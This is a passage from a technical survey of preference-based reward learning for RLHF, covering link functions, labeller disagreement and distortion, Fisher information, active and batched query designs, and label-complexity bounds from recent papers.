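The developer has to know the link function to convert win frequencies into rewards. Suppose a new policy wins 99% of comparisons on one prompt but loses 80% on each of three others. With a logistic link, the gain is 4.60 and the losses add up to 4.16, so the new policy is better. With Thurstone's normal link, the gain is 2.33 and the losses add up to 2.52, so it is worse. The two links usually fit data almost equally well, yet the choice between them can change which policy the developer should choose.

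Whitfill and Slocum raise a more basic objection, that the frequency of a preference may not measure its importance at all. Almost every labeller will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and accurate health advice to dangerous advice. The two frequencies are nearly the same, although the second difference matters far more.

An even split is ambiguous too, because the two responses may be equally good or labellers may have overlooked a serious flaw in one. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models this by multiplying each reward difference by a sensitivity that can vary from pair to pair. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because the flaw in C is easy to see next to B. The majority is correct on every pair, but the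 best-fitting Bradley–Terry model scores B above A, because B's large win over C raises its score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

In this example, majority votes would still identify A, but varying sensitivity destroys the information about scale. Xing proves that if the sensitivities are unknown, any set of rewards that agrees with the majorities can fit the frequencies, so the frequencies reveal no more than exact answers would. If labellers may also have an unknown bias on each pair, such as a preference for whichever response looks longer, any rewards at all can fit the data.

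Sensitivity also differs between people. Xing analysed 31,854 judgments by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The slope of the logistic curve ranged from 0.45 for the least sensitive person to 2.70 for the most sensitive. If the least sensitive person labelled prompt 1 in the two-prompt example and the most sensitive labelled prompt 2, rewards of 3z and −z would look like 1.35z and −2.7z, and the developer would move z the wrong way. Assigning labellers to prompts at random would correct this for small reward differences, because each prompt would then have the same average slope. It wouldn't correct differences that come from the prompts themselves, such as flaws that everyone finds hard to notice. The questions about the bars had objectively correct answers, so the sixfold range may not carry over to judgments of text.

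Xing also tested whether any set of scores could account for 15,001 votes on 32 language models in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds around any cycle of models must add up to zero. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. This suggests that the model does not fit these votes exactly, though counting ties as half wins made the evidence weaker. The model's average error is small, since the best-fitting scores lost only 0.0034 bits per vote. The votes also mix many users and prompts, so the cycles need not come from varying sensitivity.

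### Labellers who disagree

Many labellers with different tastes create the same difficulty as many prompts that the model can't tell apart. Choosing a policy that serves them all requires knowing how much each of them cares. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that knowing the link is logistic isn't enough to determine this.

In their model, each labeller has utilities between 0 and 1 for the responses and prefers x to y with probability

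σ(λ(u(x) − u(y))).

The steepness λ is the same for everyone. Distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves with unlimited comparisons, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss. If each labeller answers only one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(λ/2) · (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

when there are many responses. For a labeller who would choose the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time, λ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

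For example, suppose that λ = 4.6 and that 19% of labellers give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The other 81% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.1. When the special response is compared with any other, the minority chooses it 99% of the time and the majority 39% of the time, so it wins 50% of the time overall. All other pairs also split evenly, so a method can find the special response only by luck, even though its average utility is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the others.

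This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the utility difference grows. A difference of 1 is ten times as large as a difference of 0.1, but it moves the probability only about 4.3 times as far from one half. The small steps that Chen and colleagues use avoid this because the curve is nearly straight close to zero. A labeller who compares two finished texts has to judge them however large the difference in utility is.

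If the same labeller answered repeatedly with independent errors, the answers would reveal that person's utilities and remove the problem. A few answers from each person might also help, because supporters of the special response would choose it repeatedly and so could be identified. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the bound still applies to standard methods, including the Bradley–Terry fit, when each labeller answers several questions.

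One method achieves the bound. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other allowed policy. Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic curve by straight lines, which turns win rates into statements about average utility. For λ = 4.6, if a policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the best policy, then

0.25 × (its average utility) ≥ 0.107 × (the best average utility).

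It therefore achieves at least 43% of the best average utility, which is a distortion of at most 2.34.

The standard procedure, which fits one Bradley–Terry reward model to everyone's labels, can do worse. Its distortion is at least about λ when λ is large, and can grow exponentially in λ if the policy must stay close to its starting point. Suppose 5% of labellers value response b at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 95% value c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0. Against c, b wins 5.9% of comparisons and a wins 5.1%. If nearly all the labels involve c, the reward model scores b above a, although a has four times b's average utility and beats b 70% of the time. A policy that rarely writes c and can't move far from its starting point then learns to write b.

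Choosing the pairs adaptively doesn't lower the limit. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, study a method that always includes a response from the current policy in the comparison. For 16 responses, this reduces the number of comparisons in their guarantee by a factor of eight but doesn't change the distortion with unlimited comparisons.

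Knowing something about the users can lower distortion. If almost all members of a group have the same favourite response and the policy can recognise the group, distortion for that group approaches 1. Brodkey and colleagues tested this with people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 when the policy took groups into account and 1.28 under Nash learning with a single policy for everyone, both far below the worst case.

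### Asking how much better

A direct remedy is to ask labellers for the missing scale. For more than 25,000 pairs, Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They then trained models to predict these amounts instead of only the winner. If the amounts equal the true reward differences, this method selects the best policy once it has enough data.

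Labellers reported that stating an amount took about 6–10% longer than choosing a winner. The following table compares direct preference optimisation with a version that uses the payments:

| Measure | Winners only | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model the labeller preferred overall | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Favoured the preferred response on new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
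| The same, for differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first row is the most direct evidence, because labellers also said which of two models they preferred as a whole. The models differed on only three prompts so that labellers could make that judgment. In the 48 of 401 cases where the two methods disagreed, payments led to the preferred model 92% of the time and winners alone 33% of the time, with ties counted as a success for both. But winners alone were enough in most cases, so the typical loss in this small setting was much smaller than the theorems allow.

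The next three rows suggest that the payments shift effort towards larger differences and away from style. Arena-Hard measures how often a model wins against GPT-4 and doesn't weight prompts by importance, so it can't measure the benefit the theory predicts.

In a separate simulation, Whitfill and Slocum used another model's scores as the true rewards. Training on exact reward differences for 2,000 steps gave better results than training on winners for 14,000. Human estimates of these differences contain errors, so the advantage would probably be smaller in practice.

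Other parts of Whitfill and Slocum's case are weaker. Models trained on payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error, but that test favours models trained on payments. They also argue that the Bradley–Terry model implies a logistic distribution of payment amounts, and that the actual amounts don't follow one. But the model's assumption is about how often labellers choose each response in a given pair, not how reward differences vary from one pair to another.

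The payments were also hypothetical, and treating them as rewards assumes that each extra dollar has the same value. To make labellers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation. This assumes that every labeller has the same typical strength of preference, which can't be tested with the data.

Developers may not need an amount for every pair. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that adds on the order of log² m scores per voter, or per prompt in their analogy, to the rankings, which keeps the loss within a constant factor. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead uses two fixed quality thresholds. Its model gives each response an average reward and a spread. Comparisons can't determine the scale of either, but the probability that each response exceeds each threshold determines both.

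Response times may provide some of this information without an extra question. In the experiment with tilted bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, compared with 0.0001 bits for the answer itself. Response times also depend on how hard a difference is to see, so a slow answer could mean either a small difference or one that was hard to see.

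## Theorems on learning a reward model from preference labels

Suppose none of the obstacles in the previous section arise, so all labellers follow the same Bradley–Terry model and the reward is a weighted sum of d features that the developer can compute. How many labels are then needed to estimate the weights well enough?

We write the reward as r(q, a) = ⟨θ, φ(q, a)⟩, where φ(q, a) is the feature vector of response a to prompt q, and θ is the vector of unknown weights. For two responses to the same prompt, the feature contrast z is the first response's feature vector minus the second's. The difference in their rewards, ⟨θ, z⟩, is also the logit, or log-odds, that a labeller picks the first response.

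### The information in one label

Let p = σ(⟨θ, z⟩) be the probability that the labeller picks the first response. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the weight vector θ that makes the recorded labels most probable. A label helps most when its log-probability curves sharply as the weights change, because the peak of the likelihood is then easy to locate.

The log-probability is log p if the labeller picks the first response and log(1 − p) otherwise. Its slope with respect to the logit is 1 − p in the first case and −p in the second. In both cases the slope falls at the rate p(1 − p) as the logit rises. If there is only one feature, raising its weight by one unit raises the logit by z, so the curvature with respect to the weight is

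p(1 − p) · z².

This is the Fisher information in the label. With d features it becomes the matrix p(1 − p) · zzᵀ, which gives the information about every combination of weights. Information adds across independent labels, and the standard error of an estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total.

p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at a tie to 0.0177 at a logit of 4, so a label with the same feature contrast carries about one-fourteenth as much information. Estimating a reward difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 labels if the true difference is 0 and about 5,700 if it is 4.

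This is consistent with the earlier finding that close pairs take the most repetitions to settle, because settling a pair means finding out which response is better, while Fisher information measures how precisely a label determines the weights. The last column below gives the average evidence that one label provides for the true order of its pair, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reversed order.

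| Logit | P(first response wins) | p(1 − p) | Evidence about the pair's own order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.249 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 3.86 |

Compared with a label at logit 0.1, a label at logit 4 gives about 770 times as much evidence about which item in its pair ranks higher, but one-fourteenth as much information about the weights.

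The information about the weights is useful because all pairs share them. Suppose the features are accuracy and warmth, with true weights of 2 and 1. One response is one unit more accurate but two units less warm than the other, so they are equally good. After 400 labels on this pair, the developer still can't tell which response is better, but the labels show that one unit of accuracy is worth between about 1.8 and 2.2 units of warmth. If the developer also knows that warmth is desirable, this range determines the better response in every other pair that trades accuracy for warmth at a rate outside it.

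A label on two almost identical responses provides almost no information, even though they are nearly tied, because their contrast is close to zero. As Liu and colleagues point out, a good comparison needs both a large contrast and an uncertain answer. These aims conflict when two responses differ in only one feature, because a larger contrast then makes the answer more predictable. In that case, the product p(1 − p) · z² is largest at a logit of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

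### Labels collected in advance

After T labels, the squared error in the estimated reward difference, weighted by p(1 − p) and averaged over the labelled pairs, is about d/T. If p is near 1/2 for most of the pairs, the typical error is therefore about 2√(d/T).

In *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues put the human feedback used to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, at around 30,000 items. With that many labels and the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2, the typical error would be 0.32. With the 12,288 features of GPT-3, the formula gives 1.3, but it isn't reliable there because it requires the number of labels, T, to be much larger than the number of features, d.

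Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound that doesn't rely on this approximation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square error over the labelled pairs is at most of order

(1/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / T),

where γ is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest logit the assumptions allow.

A small error on the labelled pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the best responses may differ from the others in ways that few labelled pairs do. Zhu and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient Λ. Let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over the labelled pairs, and let u be the difference between the average features of the best responses and those of some reference response. Then

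Λ = √(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u).

Suppose the best responses differ from the reference only in citing a source, and 1% of the labelled pairs differ only in this feature. Λ is then 10. It would be 1 if every labelled pair differed in this feature, and infinite if none did, in which case no number of labels would help.

For fixed data, Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an expected loss in reward below order Λ√(d/T) once T is large enough. To reach a loss of ε, the developer therefore needs at least order

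Λ² · d/ε²

labels. With a coefficient of 10, that is 100 times as many as with a coefficient of 1. The bound is for the worst case among problems with the same Λ, and one of their methods matches it up to a factor that depends on γ.

That method differs from plain maximum likelihood, which can fail when a response is rarely compared. Suppose response A has a reward of 1, and B and C have rewards of 0. The dataset contains thousands of comparisons between A and B but only one between C and B, which C has a 50% chance of winning. If C wins, maximum likelihood gives it the highest score allowed, because it has no losses in the data. A policy that picks the highest-scoring response then picks C, and more comparisons between A and B don't change this. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the expected loss is at least 0.1 for any number of labels.

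Their pessimistic method scores each policy by the lowest value still plausible given the labels. In the example, A's lead over B is nearly certain, while C's could be strongly negative, so the method picks A. In the four-response case, its loss falls in proportion to 1/√T. Zhu and colleagues argue that the Kullback–Leibler penalty in policy training has a similar effect, since it keeps the policy close to responses the data cover.

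Labellers for InstructGPT ranked several responses to each prompt, and the developers split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. These pairs aren't independent, but Zhu and colleagues show that treating them as independent still leads to the right weights. With a large dataset, fitting the probability of the whole ranking gives smaller errors than fitting the pairs.

### Choosing pairs for coverage

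Developers who can choose the pairs can also improve the coverage, using either of two standard statistical criteria. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the total information matrix, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. A G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty about any pair in the pool. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two designs are the same for linear models.

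If all the pairs are close to ties, this design reduces the standard error of every pair in the pool to at most 2√(d/T). Without a design, that bound holds only on average over the labelled pairs, and a rare kind of pair can have a much larger error.

This is still passive querying, because the design depends only on the feature contrasts and the developer can draw up the whole list of questions before anyone answers one. When some pairs are far from ties, earlier answers become useful because they show where p(1 − p) is small.

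Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply the D-optimal criterion in batches. Their method first collects a set of unlabelled candidate pairs. It then builds a batch by repeatedly adding the pair that increases the determinant most, which is the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain given the pairs already chosen. It stops once the batch matches the determinant that labelling every candidate once would give. Labellers can answer the whole batch in parallel. The number of batches is of order d log T, so the developer seldom has to wait for answers before choosing more pairs.

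### Dividing uncertainty by the margin

D- and G-optimal designs can use labels on a pair whose order is already clear. Suppose the estimated logit is 3 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. A G-optimal method selects the first pair because its interval is wider. But that interval runs from 1.5 to 4.5, so the first response in that pair is almost certainly better. The second pair's interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so either response could be better.

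Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the reward model orders every pair in a given pool correctly, rather than only identifying the best response to each prompt.

Their design rule follows from the width of the intervals. Let λ be the share of the T labels that each pair receives, and let

H(λ) = sum over pairs of λ · p(1 − p) · zzᵀ

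be the average information per label. The squared standard error of a pair's logit is zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / T. The order of the pair is clear once its interval is narrower than its margin |⟨θ, z⟩|, so T must be at least of order log(1/δ) times the ratio

zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / ⟨θ, z⟩².

The pair with the largest ratio determines how many labels the whole pool needs. The best shares minimise this largest ratio, and Zhao and Jun call the resulting value ρ*. A G-optimal design minimises the largest numerator and ignores the margin.

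The margins depend on the unknown weights, so the method has to be adaptive. It starts with labels from a G-optimal design and makes a first estimate of θ. In each later round it drops the pairs whose order is clear, chooses new shares for the rest, and halves the margin it can resolve. It then repeats all the queries from these rounds and fits the final model to the new labels. The repetition is necessary because the proof's confidence bound holds only if the choice of pairs didn't depend on the labels used in the fit.

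The leading term in the number of labels is ρ* times logarithmic factors. The other terms grow roughly as d²/κ₀, where κ₀ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) in the pool, and they don't depend on how small the margins are. These terms can be huge, and with the algorithm's constants the first stage alone takes more than 800 million labels for 768 features. The theorem therefore shows how the number of labels grows as the margins shrink, but it doesn't give a realistic labelling budget.

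No method can do much better than the leading term. Consider some other weights that would reverse the order of at least one pair. A method that is reliable under both sets of weights must collect enough evidence to tell them apart. If the two sets give a pair logits that differ by s, one label on that pair provides at most s²/8 of evidence. The hardest weights to rule out are those that just turn a pair into a tie while changing the other logits as little as possible. From this, Zhao and Jun derive a lower bound on the expected number of labels of

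8κ_B · ρ* · log(1/(2.4δ)),

where κ_B is p(1 − p) at the largest logit B in the pool. The leading term is thus within a factor of 1/(8κ_B) of the lower bound, apart from logarithms and a fixed constant. This factor is about 7 for B = 4 and 373 for B = 8.

Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler greedy rule that needs no first stage. It queries the pair whose interval half-width exceeds its estimated margin by the most. In the example above, this excess is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the second pair and −1.5 for the first.

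Zhao and Jun compare this greedy rule with a G-optimal one on d pairs that each depend on a separate weight, so labels on one pair give no information about the others. All the logits are 1 except the last, which is ε. The G-optimal method spreads its labels almost evenly, so the last pair receives only about one label in d, and the method needs order d/ε² labels in total. The greedy rule stops labelling the other pairs early and needs order d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The saving would be smaller if the pairs shared weights, and Zhao and Jun don't prove a general bound for the greedy rule.

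The value of the saving depends on the goal. Both methods concentrate on the closest pairs, where a mistake loses the least reward. Confusing two responses whose rewards differ by 0.01 hardly affects the policy, but ordering them correctly takes tens of thousands of labels if the pair has its own weight. If the pool contains an exact tie, ρ* is infinite.

### Large reward differences

The factor 1/γ in the bound of Zhu and colleagues grows exponentially with the largest possible reward difference. The number of labels in the guarantee grows with 1/γ², which is about 3,200 for a difference of 4 and 8.9 million for a difference of 8. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduce this factor to 1/γ, which still grows exponentially but is 57 for a difference of 4 and about 3,000 for a difference of 8.

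*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this growth to comparisons with weak responses. Suppose a baseline response has a reward of 0 and two better ones have rewards of 8 and 10. The response with reward 8 loses to the baseline about once in 3,000 comparisons, and the one with reward 10 about once in 22,000. Labellers would have to make thousands of comparisons with the baseline to tell which of the two is better. If they compared the two directly, the better one would win 88% of the time.

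The baseline matters because many training methods draw one response from the current policy and the other from the original model. As the policy improves, its responses win nearly all of these comparisons, and the labels become uninformative.

Chen, Chen and colleagues propose SE-POPO, a method that runs in intervals. During each interval, the current policy generates the first response and a fixed opponent generates the second. The method searches for a policy that beats this opponent as often as possible, and that policy becomes the opponent in the next interval.

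Suppose the best response has a reward of 10 and the first opponent has a reward of 0. The best response would win almost every time, so a policy whose win rate is within ten percentage points of the best possible wins about 90% of its comparisons. If the policy always gives the same response, that response must have a reward of at least 2.2. After a second interval the reward is at least 4.4, and so on. A weak opponent is enough for this progress, because the method only has to learn that the policy usually wins.

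Once the opponent is good enough, win rates translate into rewards at a moderate cost. Let R be the range of the rewards. If a response is at most 1 point better than the opponent, its distance from the best reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate against that opponent. About R intervals are enough to reach this stage, and the total number of labels is of order

d · R⁷/ε²,

multiplied by logarithmic factors, one of which depends on the number of candidate reward functions.

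This is the first bound for the Bradley–Terry model that grows polynomially with the reward range R. Ignoring constants, however, R⁷ is larger than e^R until R reaches about 21, where the worst response would beat the best about once in two billion comparisons. The theorem therefore shows that exponential growth is avoidable, but not that the method needs fewer labels at ordinary ranges. The main version also assumes that the win probabilities are linear in d features, which isn't true of a Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards. An extension uses a more general measure of complexity instead.

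### Optimism and uninformative questions

A method that collects labels during policy training has to try responses it knows little about. The usual approach, called optimism, is to treat each uncertain response as if it were as good as the existing labels allow. Either the response turns out to be good, or the new labels correct the estimate. But a comparison measures only the difference in reward between two responses, and the pair an optimistic method picks may not reduce uncertainty about the important difference.

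*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves this for value-incentivised preference optimisation. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, one with a reward of 1 and the others with a reward of 0. The method draws both responses in each comparison from the current policy, but measures optimism relative to a fixed mixture that is mostly the good response.

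With probability 4/9, the first comparison is between the two bad responses. It provides no information about how either compares with the good one, so optimism gives both high scores. The policy then picks the good response with probability at most e^(−r_max/β), where r_max is the highest reward allowed and β is the weight of the Kullback–Leibler penalty. The next comparison is therefore almost certainly between the two bad responses again, and the uncertainty about the good one remains.

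Li and Yan show that, with probability at least 16%, the loss stays at least 1/2 for about e^(r_max/β)/2 rounds. They cite 0.01 to 0.02 as the best range of β for InstructGPT. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.02, the method could keep collecting uninformative comparisons for more than 10²¹ rounds.

Li and Yan show that an obvious repair, drawing the second response from a fixed reference policy and measuring optimism relative to that policy, can also fail. In their second example, the reference policy almost always gives a response with a reward of 0, while the two responses that matter have rewards of r_max and r_max − 2. Both beat the reference response nearly every time, as in the example with rewards of 8 and 10. For up to e^(r_max)/2 rounds, the loss stays at or above 0.01 with probability at least 1/64. These figures are much weaker than the first example's, but they rule out any guarantee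 that this method learns quickly.

Li and Yan's own method compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measures optimism relative to the current one. Its questions therefore concern the differences that the method is uncertain about, and the opponent improves over time. For A responses to a single prompt and no Kullback–Leibler penalty, they prove a total regret of order

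(A^1.5 · r_max^1.5 + A² · r_max) · √T,

ignoring logarithms. The bound has no exponential factor, but it treats the responses as unrelated. The number of possible texts is so large that a bound proportional to A² is of no direct use for a language model. A useful version would have to replace A with something like the number of features, and Li and Yan prove none.

### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

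Policy training may score millions of responses. A reward model fitted in advance can score them all reliably only if its labels already cover the responses that the policy will produce. Asking labellers about every new response would avoid this problem, but the number of labels needed would grow with the length of the training run.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) describes an interface that combines the two approaches. It keeps every reward function that fits the answers so far. When the reinforcement-learning algorithm requests the reward of a response, the interface checks how much these functions disagree about the difference between that reward and the reward of a fixed reference response. If they nearly agree, it returns the value without asking labellers. If they don't, labellers compare the response with the reference many times. The interface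 then converts the win frequency into a reward difference and discards the functions that no longer fit.

The number of comparisons the interface has to ask for depends on the eluder dimension of the reward class. This is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for each input, some two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but differ noticeably on this one. For rewards that are linear in d features, the eluder dimension is about d, up to logarithmic factors, because the reward differences for d independent contrasts determine all the others.

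Let d now stand for the eluder dimension, ε for the error in rewards that the reinforcement-learning algorithm can tolerate, and α for the smallest slope of the link function over the range of rewards. There are about d surprises, and each takes order d/(α²ε²) answers, so the total is of order

d² / (α²ε²).

This bound doesn't depend on how many responses the algorithm scores during training. With d = 10, ε = 0.1 and reward differences of at most 1, the bound is about 260,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

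The slope α is small when reward differences are large, so this bound also grows exponentially with the reward range. Comparing every response with the same reference makes this worse, which is the problem SE-POPO was designed to avoid. Wang and colleagues also assume that the link function is known and that errors are independent when labellers answer the same question repeatedly.

Sekhari and colleagues' method also asks a labeller only when necessary, but it needs to know only which response is best, not its reward. Prompts arrive one at a time, possibly in the most difficult order. For each prompt, the method lists every response that is best under at least one reward function that fits the labeller's answers so far. If the list has only one response, the method uses it without asking. Otherwise it asks the labeller to compare two responses drawn from the list.

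Suppose that for every prompt, the best response has a reward at least Δ higher than any other. Whenever the list contains two responses, some of the remaining reward functions must disagree by at least Δ, and the eluder dimension limits how often this can happen. For N prompts, the number of questions is at most of order

min{N, d²/Δ²}.

With d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, d²/Δ² is 10,000, so labellers would see at most 1% of a million prompts.

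This short form leaves out two large factors from the full bound. One is A³, where A is the number of responses per prompt, and the other is the cube of a quantity that is of order d for linear rewards. With two responses per prompt, these factors raise the figure from 10,000 to about 80 million. That is more than the number of prompts, so the guarantee would be no better than asking about every one. Sekhari and colleagues show that the dependence on Δ, at least, can't be improved, because any method whose regret is at most of order √(AN) in the worst case must ask order A/Δ² questions on some problem.

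If some prompts have two almost equally good responses, no useful Δ holds for every prompt. The bound then has an extra term that grows with the square of the number of prompts whose gap is below a chosen threshold. The method keeps querying these prompts, even though choosing the second-best response would reduce the reward very little.

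## Which optimisation bounds apply to reward models

Theorems about search and theorems about reward learning both bound the number of comparisons needed, but a search algorithm only has to return one good option, while a reward model has to score every response. Scores that are accurate enough everywhere also identify a good option, so learning them takes at least as many comparisons as searching does.

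### An accurate model picks a good response

Let r(a) be the true reward of candidate a, and let r̂(a) be the model's score. Comparisons never determine a constant added to every score, so suppose only that, for some constant c,

|r(a) − r̂(a) − c| ≤ ε/2

for every candidate. Let a* be the best candidate and â the one with the highest score. Then

r(a*) ≤ r̂(a*) + c + ε/2 ≤ r̂(â) + c + ε/2 ≤ r(â) + ε.

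The first and last steps use the model's accuracy, and the middle step holds because â has the highest score. So â is at most ε worse than the best response. No better guarantee is possible. If the true rewards are 1 and 0 and the model scores both responses 0.5, every score is within 0.5 of the truth, but a developer who breaks the tie by choosing the worse response loses 1 in reward.

If every score from a reward model is less than ε/2 from the truth, the point with the highest score has an error below ε. Picking that point takes no extra labels, so a method that learns such a model from T labels is also a search method that uses T comparison queries, and every lower bound for search to accuracy ε applies to it. For example, under Thurstone's normal link, reaching an expected error below 0.0004 on the unit ball in 100 dimensions takes at least 500,000 comparisons. Learning a reward model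 for the same objectives with every score less than 0.0002 from the truth therefore takes at least as many labels.

With many prompts, the constant c can differ from prompt to prompt, as long as the developer picks a response to each prompt separately.

The reverse doesn't hold. A fast search method isn't necessarily a fast way to learn a reward model, because a search can find the best response without learning the order of the others or the gaps in reward between them.

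The argument holds only if the objectives that make the search hard are among the rewards that the learning method has to handle, and if a label gives no more information than an answer in the search problem does. The second condition fails if labellers also state how much better the winner is.

The bound also depends on the objective. Policy training maximises reward minus a Kullback–Leibler penalty with weight β. Small reward errors cause less loss under this objective because a small change in the policy has no first-order effect at the maximum. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) shows that the loss is at most 1/β times an average of the squared reward errors. If every score is within 0.05 of the truth and β = 1, the loss is at most 0.0025, whereas a developer who picks the highest score can lose 0.1.

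Under the penalised objective, an error of about √(βε) is small enough to keep the loss to ε, so the number of labels can grow as 1/(βε) instead of 1/ε². Search bounds of order 1/ε² therefore don't apply to this objective once ε is below β.

### Models that are accurate on average

Developers usually collect labels on responses that a reference policy generates. Training then controls the average error over those responses, not the error on each one.

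Suppose the reference policy chooses with equal probability among 10,000 responses, one with a reward of 1 and the rest with a reward of 0. A model that scores every response 0 has a root-mean-square error of 0.01, and learning it takes no labels. Finding the good response takes at least 5,000 comparisons in the worst case, because each comparison covers only two responses. A lower bound for finding the best response therefore doesn't apply to learning a model with a small average error.

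Such a model may also be of little use for finding the best response. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove this for every method that selects responses using only the reference policy and an imperfect reward model. Their bound depends on a coverage coefficient C. If the best policy always gives one particular response, C is one divided by the probability that the reference policy writes it. For any C of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, each method has some problem on which it loses at least

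¼ · √(C × mean squared error).

In the example, C is 10,000 and the mean squared error is 0.0001, so the bound is 0.25. A developer who picks among the tied scores at random loses almost 1.

An error in the other direction, where a bad response scores too high, can lead the developer to choose that response. Suppose 9,999 of 10,000 responses have a reward of 1 and correct scores, and the other has a reward of 0 but a score of 2. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. It returns the bad response 0.1% of the time when N = 10 and 63% of the time when N = 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N sampling can get worse once N passes a threshold. They also find that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first rises with N and then falls. A selection rule that limits how far the choice can move from the reference policy avoids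 the decline.

Developers often measure a reward model by the share of pairs it orders correctly, which is different from the error in its scores. A model that orders every pair correctly always gives the best candidate the highest score. But *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow. If the true rewards are 4, 1 and 0 and the scores are 0.004, 0.001 and 0, the order is right, but the scores are so close together that each training step barely changes the policy. In the experiments of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 correlated negatively with the improvement in the trained language model.

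### Hard objectives outside the reward class

A lower bound describes the hardest objectives in a class. If the developer's class of possible rewards excludes those objectives, the bound may not hold for that class.

The hard cases of Jamieson and colleagues are round bowls with their minimum at a corner c of a cube. Turned upside down to give a reward, such a bowl is

−(τ/2) · ‖x − c‖² = τ⟨c, x⟩ − (τ/2) · ‖x‖² − constant.

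This is a weighted sum of the d coordinates of x and ‖x‖², so a linear reward model with these d + 1 features can represent the hard bowls.

A developer who knows that the reward is one of these bowls, but not where its peak is, can rule out Shamir's hard functions. Comparisons between distant points are then informative again. Shamir's bound of order d²/ε² doesn't apply here, even though the search space has d dimensions.

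A smaller class of reward functions can require even fewer comparisons. If the reward has to be one of two known functions, a few answers from labellers about a pair on which the two clearly disagree are enough to identify it, whatever the value of d.

Errors in the answers are less of an obstacle to transferring lower bounds. The bound of order d · min{d, √A} for smooth convex objectives holds even for a searcher who sees exact values. Such a searcher could simulate a Bradley–Terry labeller by tossing a coin weighted according to the difference between the two values, so the bound also holds for a searcher who sees only the labeller's answers.

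### Sampled responses and batches of labels

Upper bounds from the convex theorems don't apply to reward models if they rely on constructing any two points and comparing them. A developer can't write a response with 768 exact feature values, and usually samples responses instead. If the best response has a probability of 1 in 10,000, drawing it for the first time takes 10,000 samples on average.

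Lower bounds still hold when the queries are restricted but the candidates stay the same, because the restriction can only make the search harder. They may not hold if the restriction also reduces the set of candidates. For example, a bound for finding the best point in a 768-dimensional cube doesn't apply to a developer who only has to choose the best of 16 given responses. The developer can do this with 15 exact comparisons, however many features there are.

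A lower bound for adaptive methods also applies to methods that send pairs to labellers in batches, since an adaptive method can choose pairs without using the latest answers.

Upper bounds for adaptive methods don't apply when comparisons are sent in batches. The search among 64 lenses takes six comparisons if the searcher waits for each answer and 63 if all the questions are sent together. With two batches, it takes 14. The first seven comparisons test the boundaries between eight blocks of eight lenses to find the block that contains the best lens, and the next seven compare all the neighbours within that block. Three batches reduce the total to nine, so very few rounds are enough to get much of the benefit of adaptive querying.

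### Which d counts

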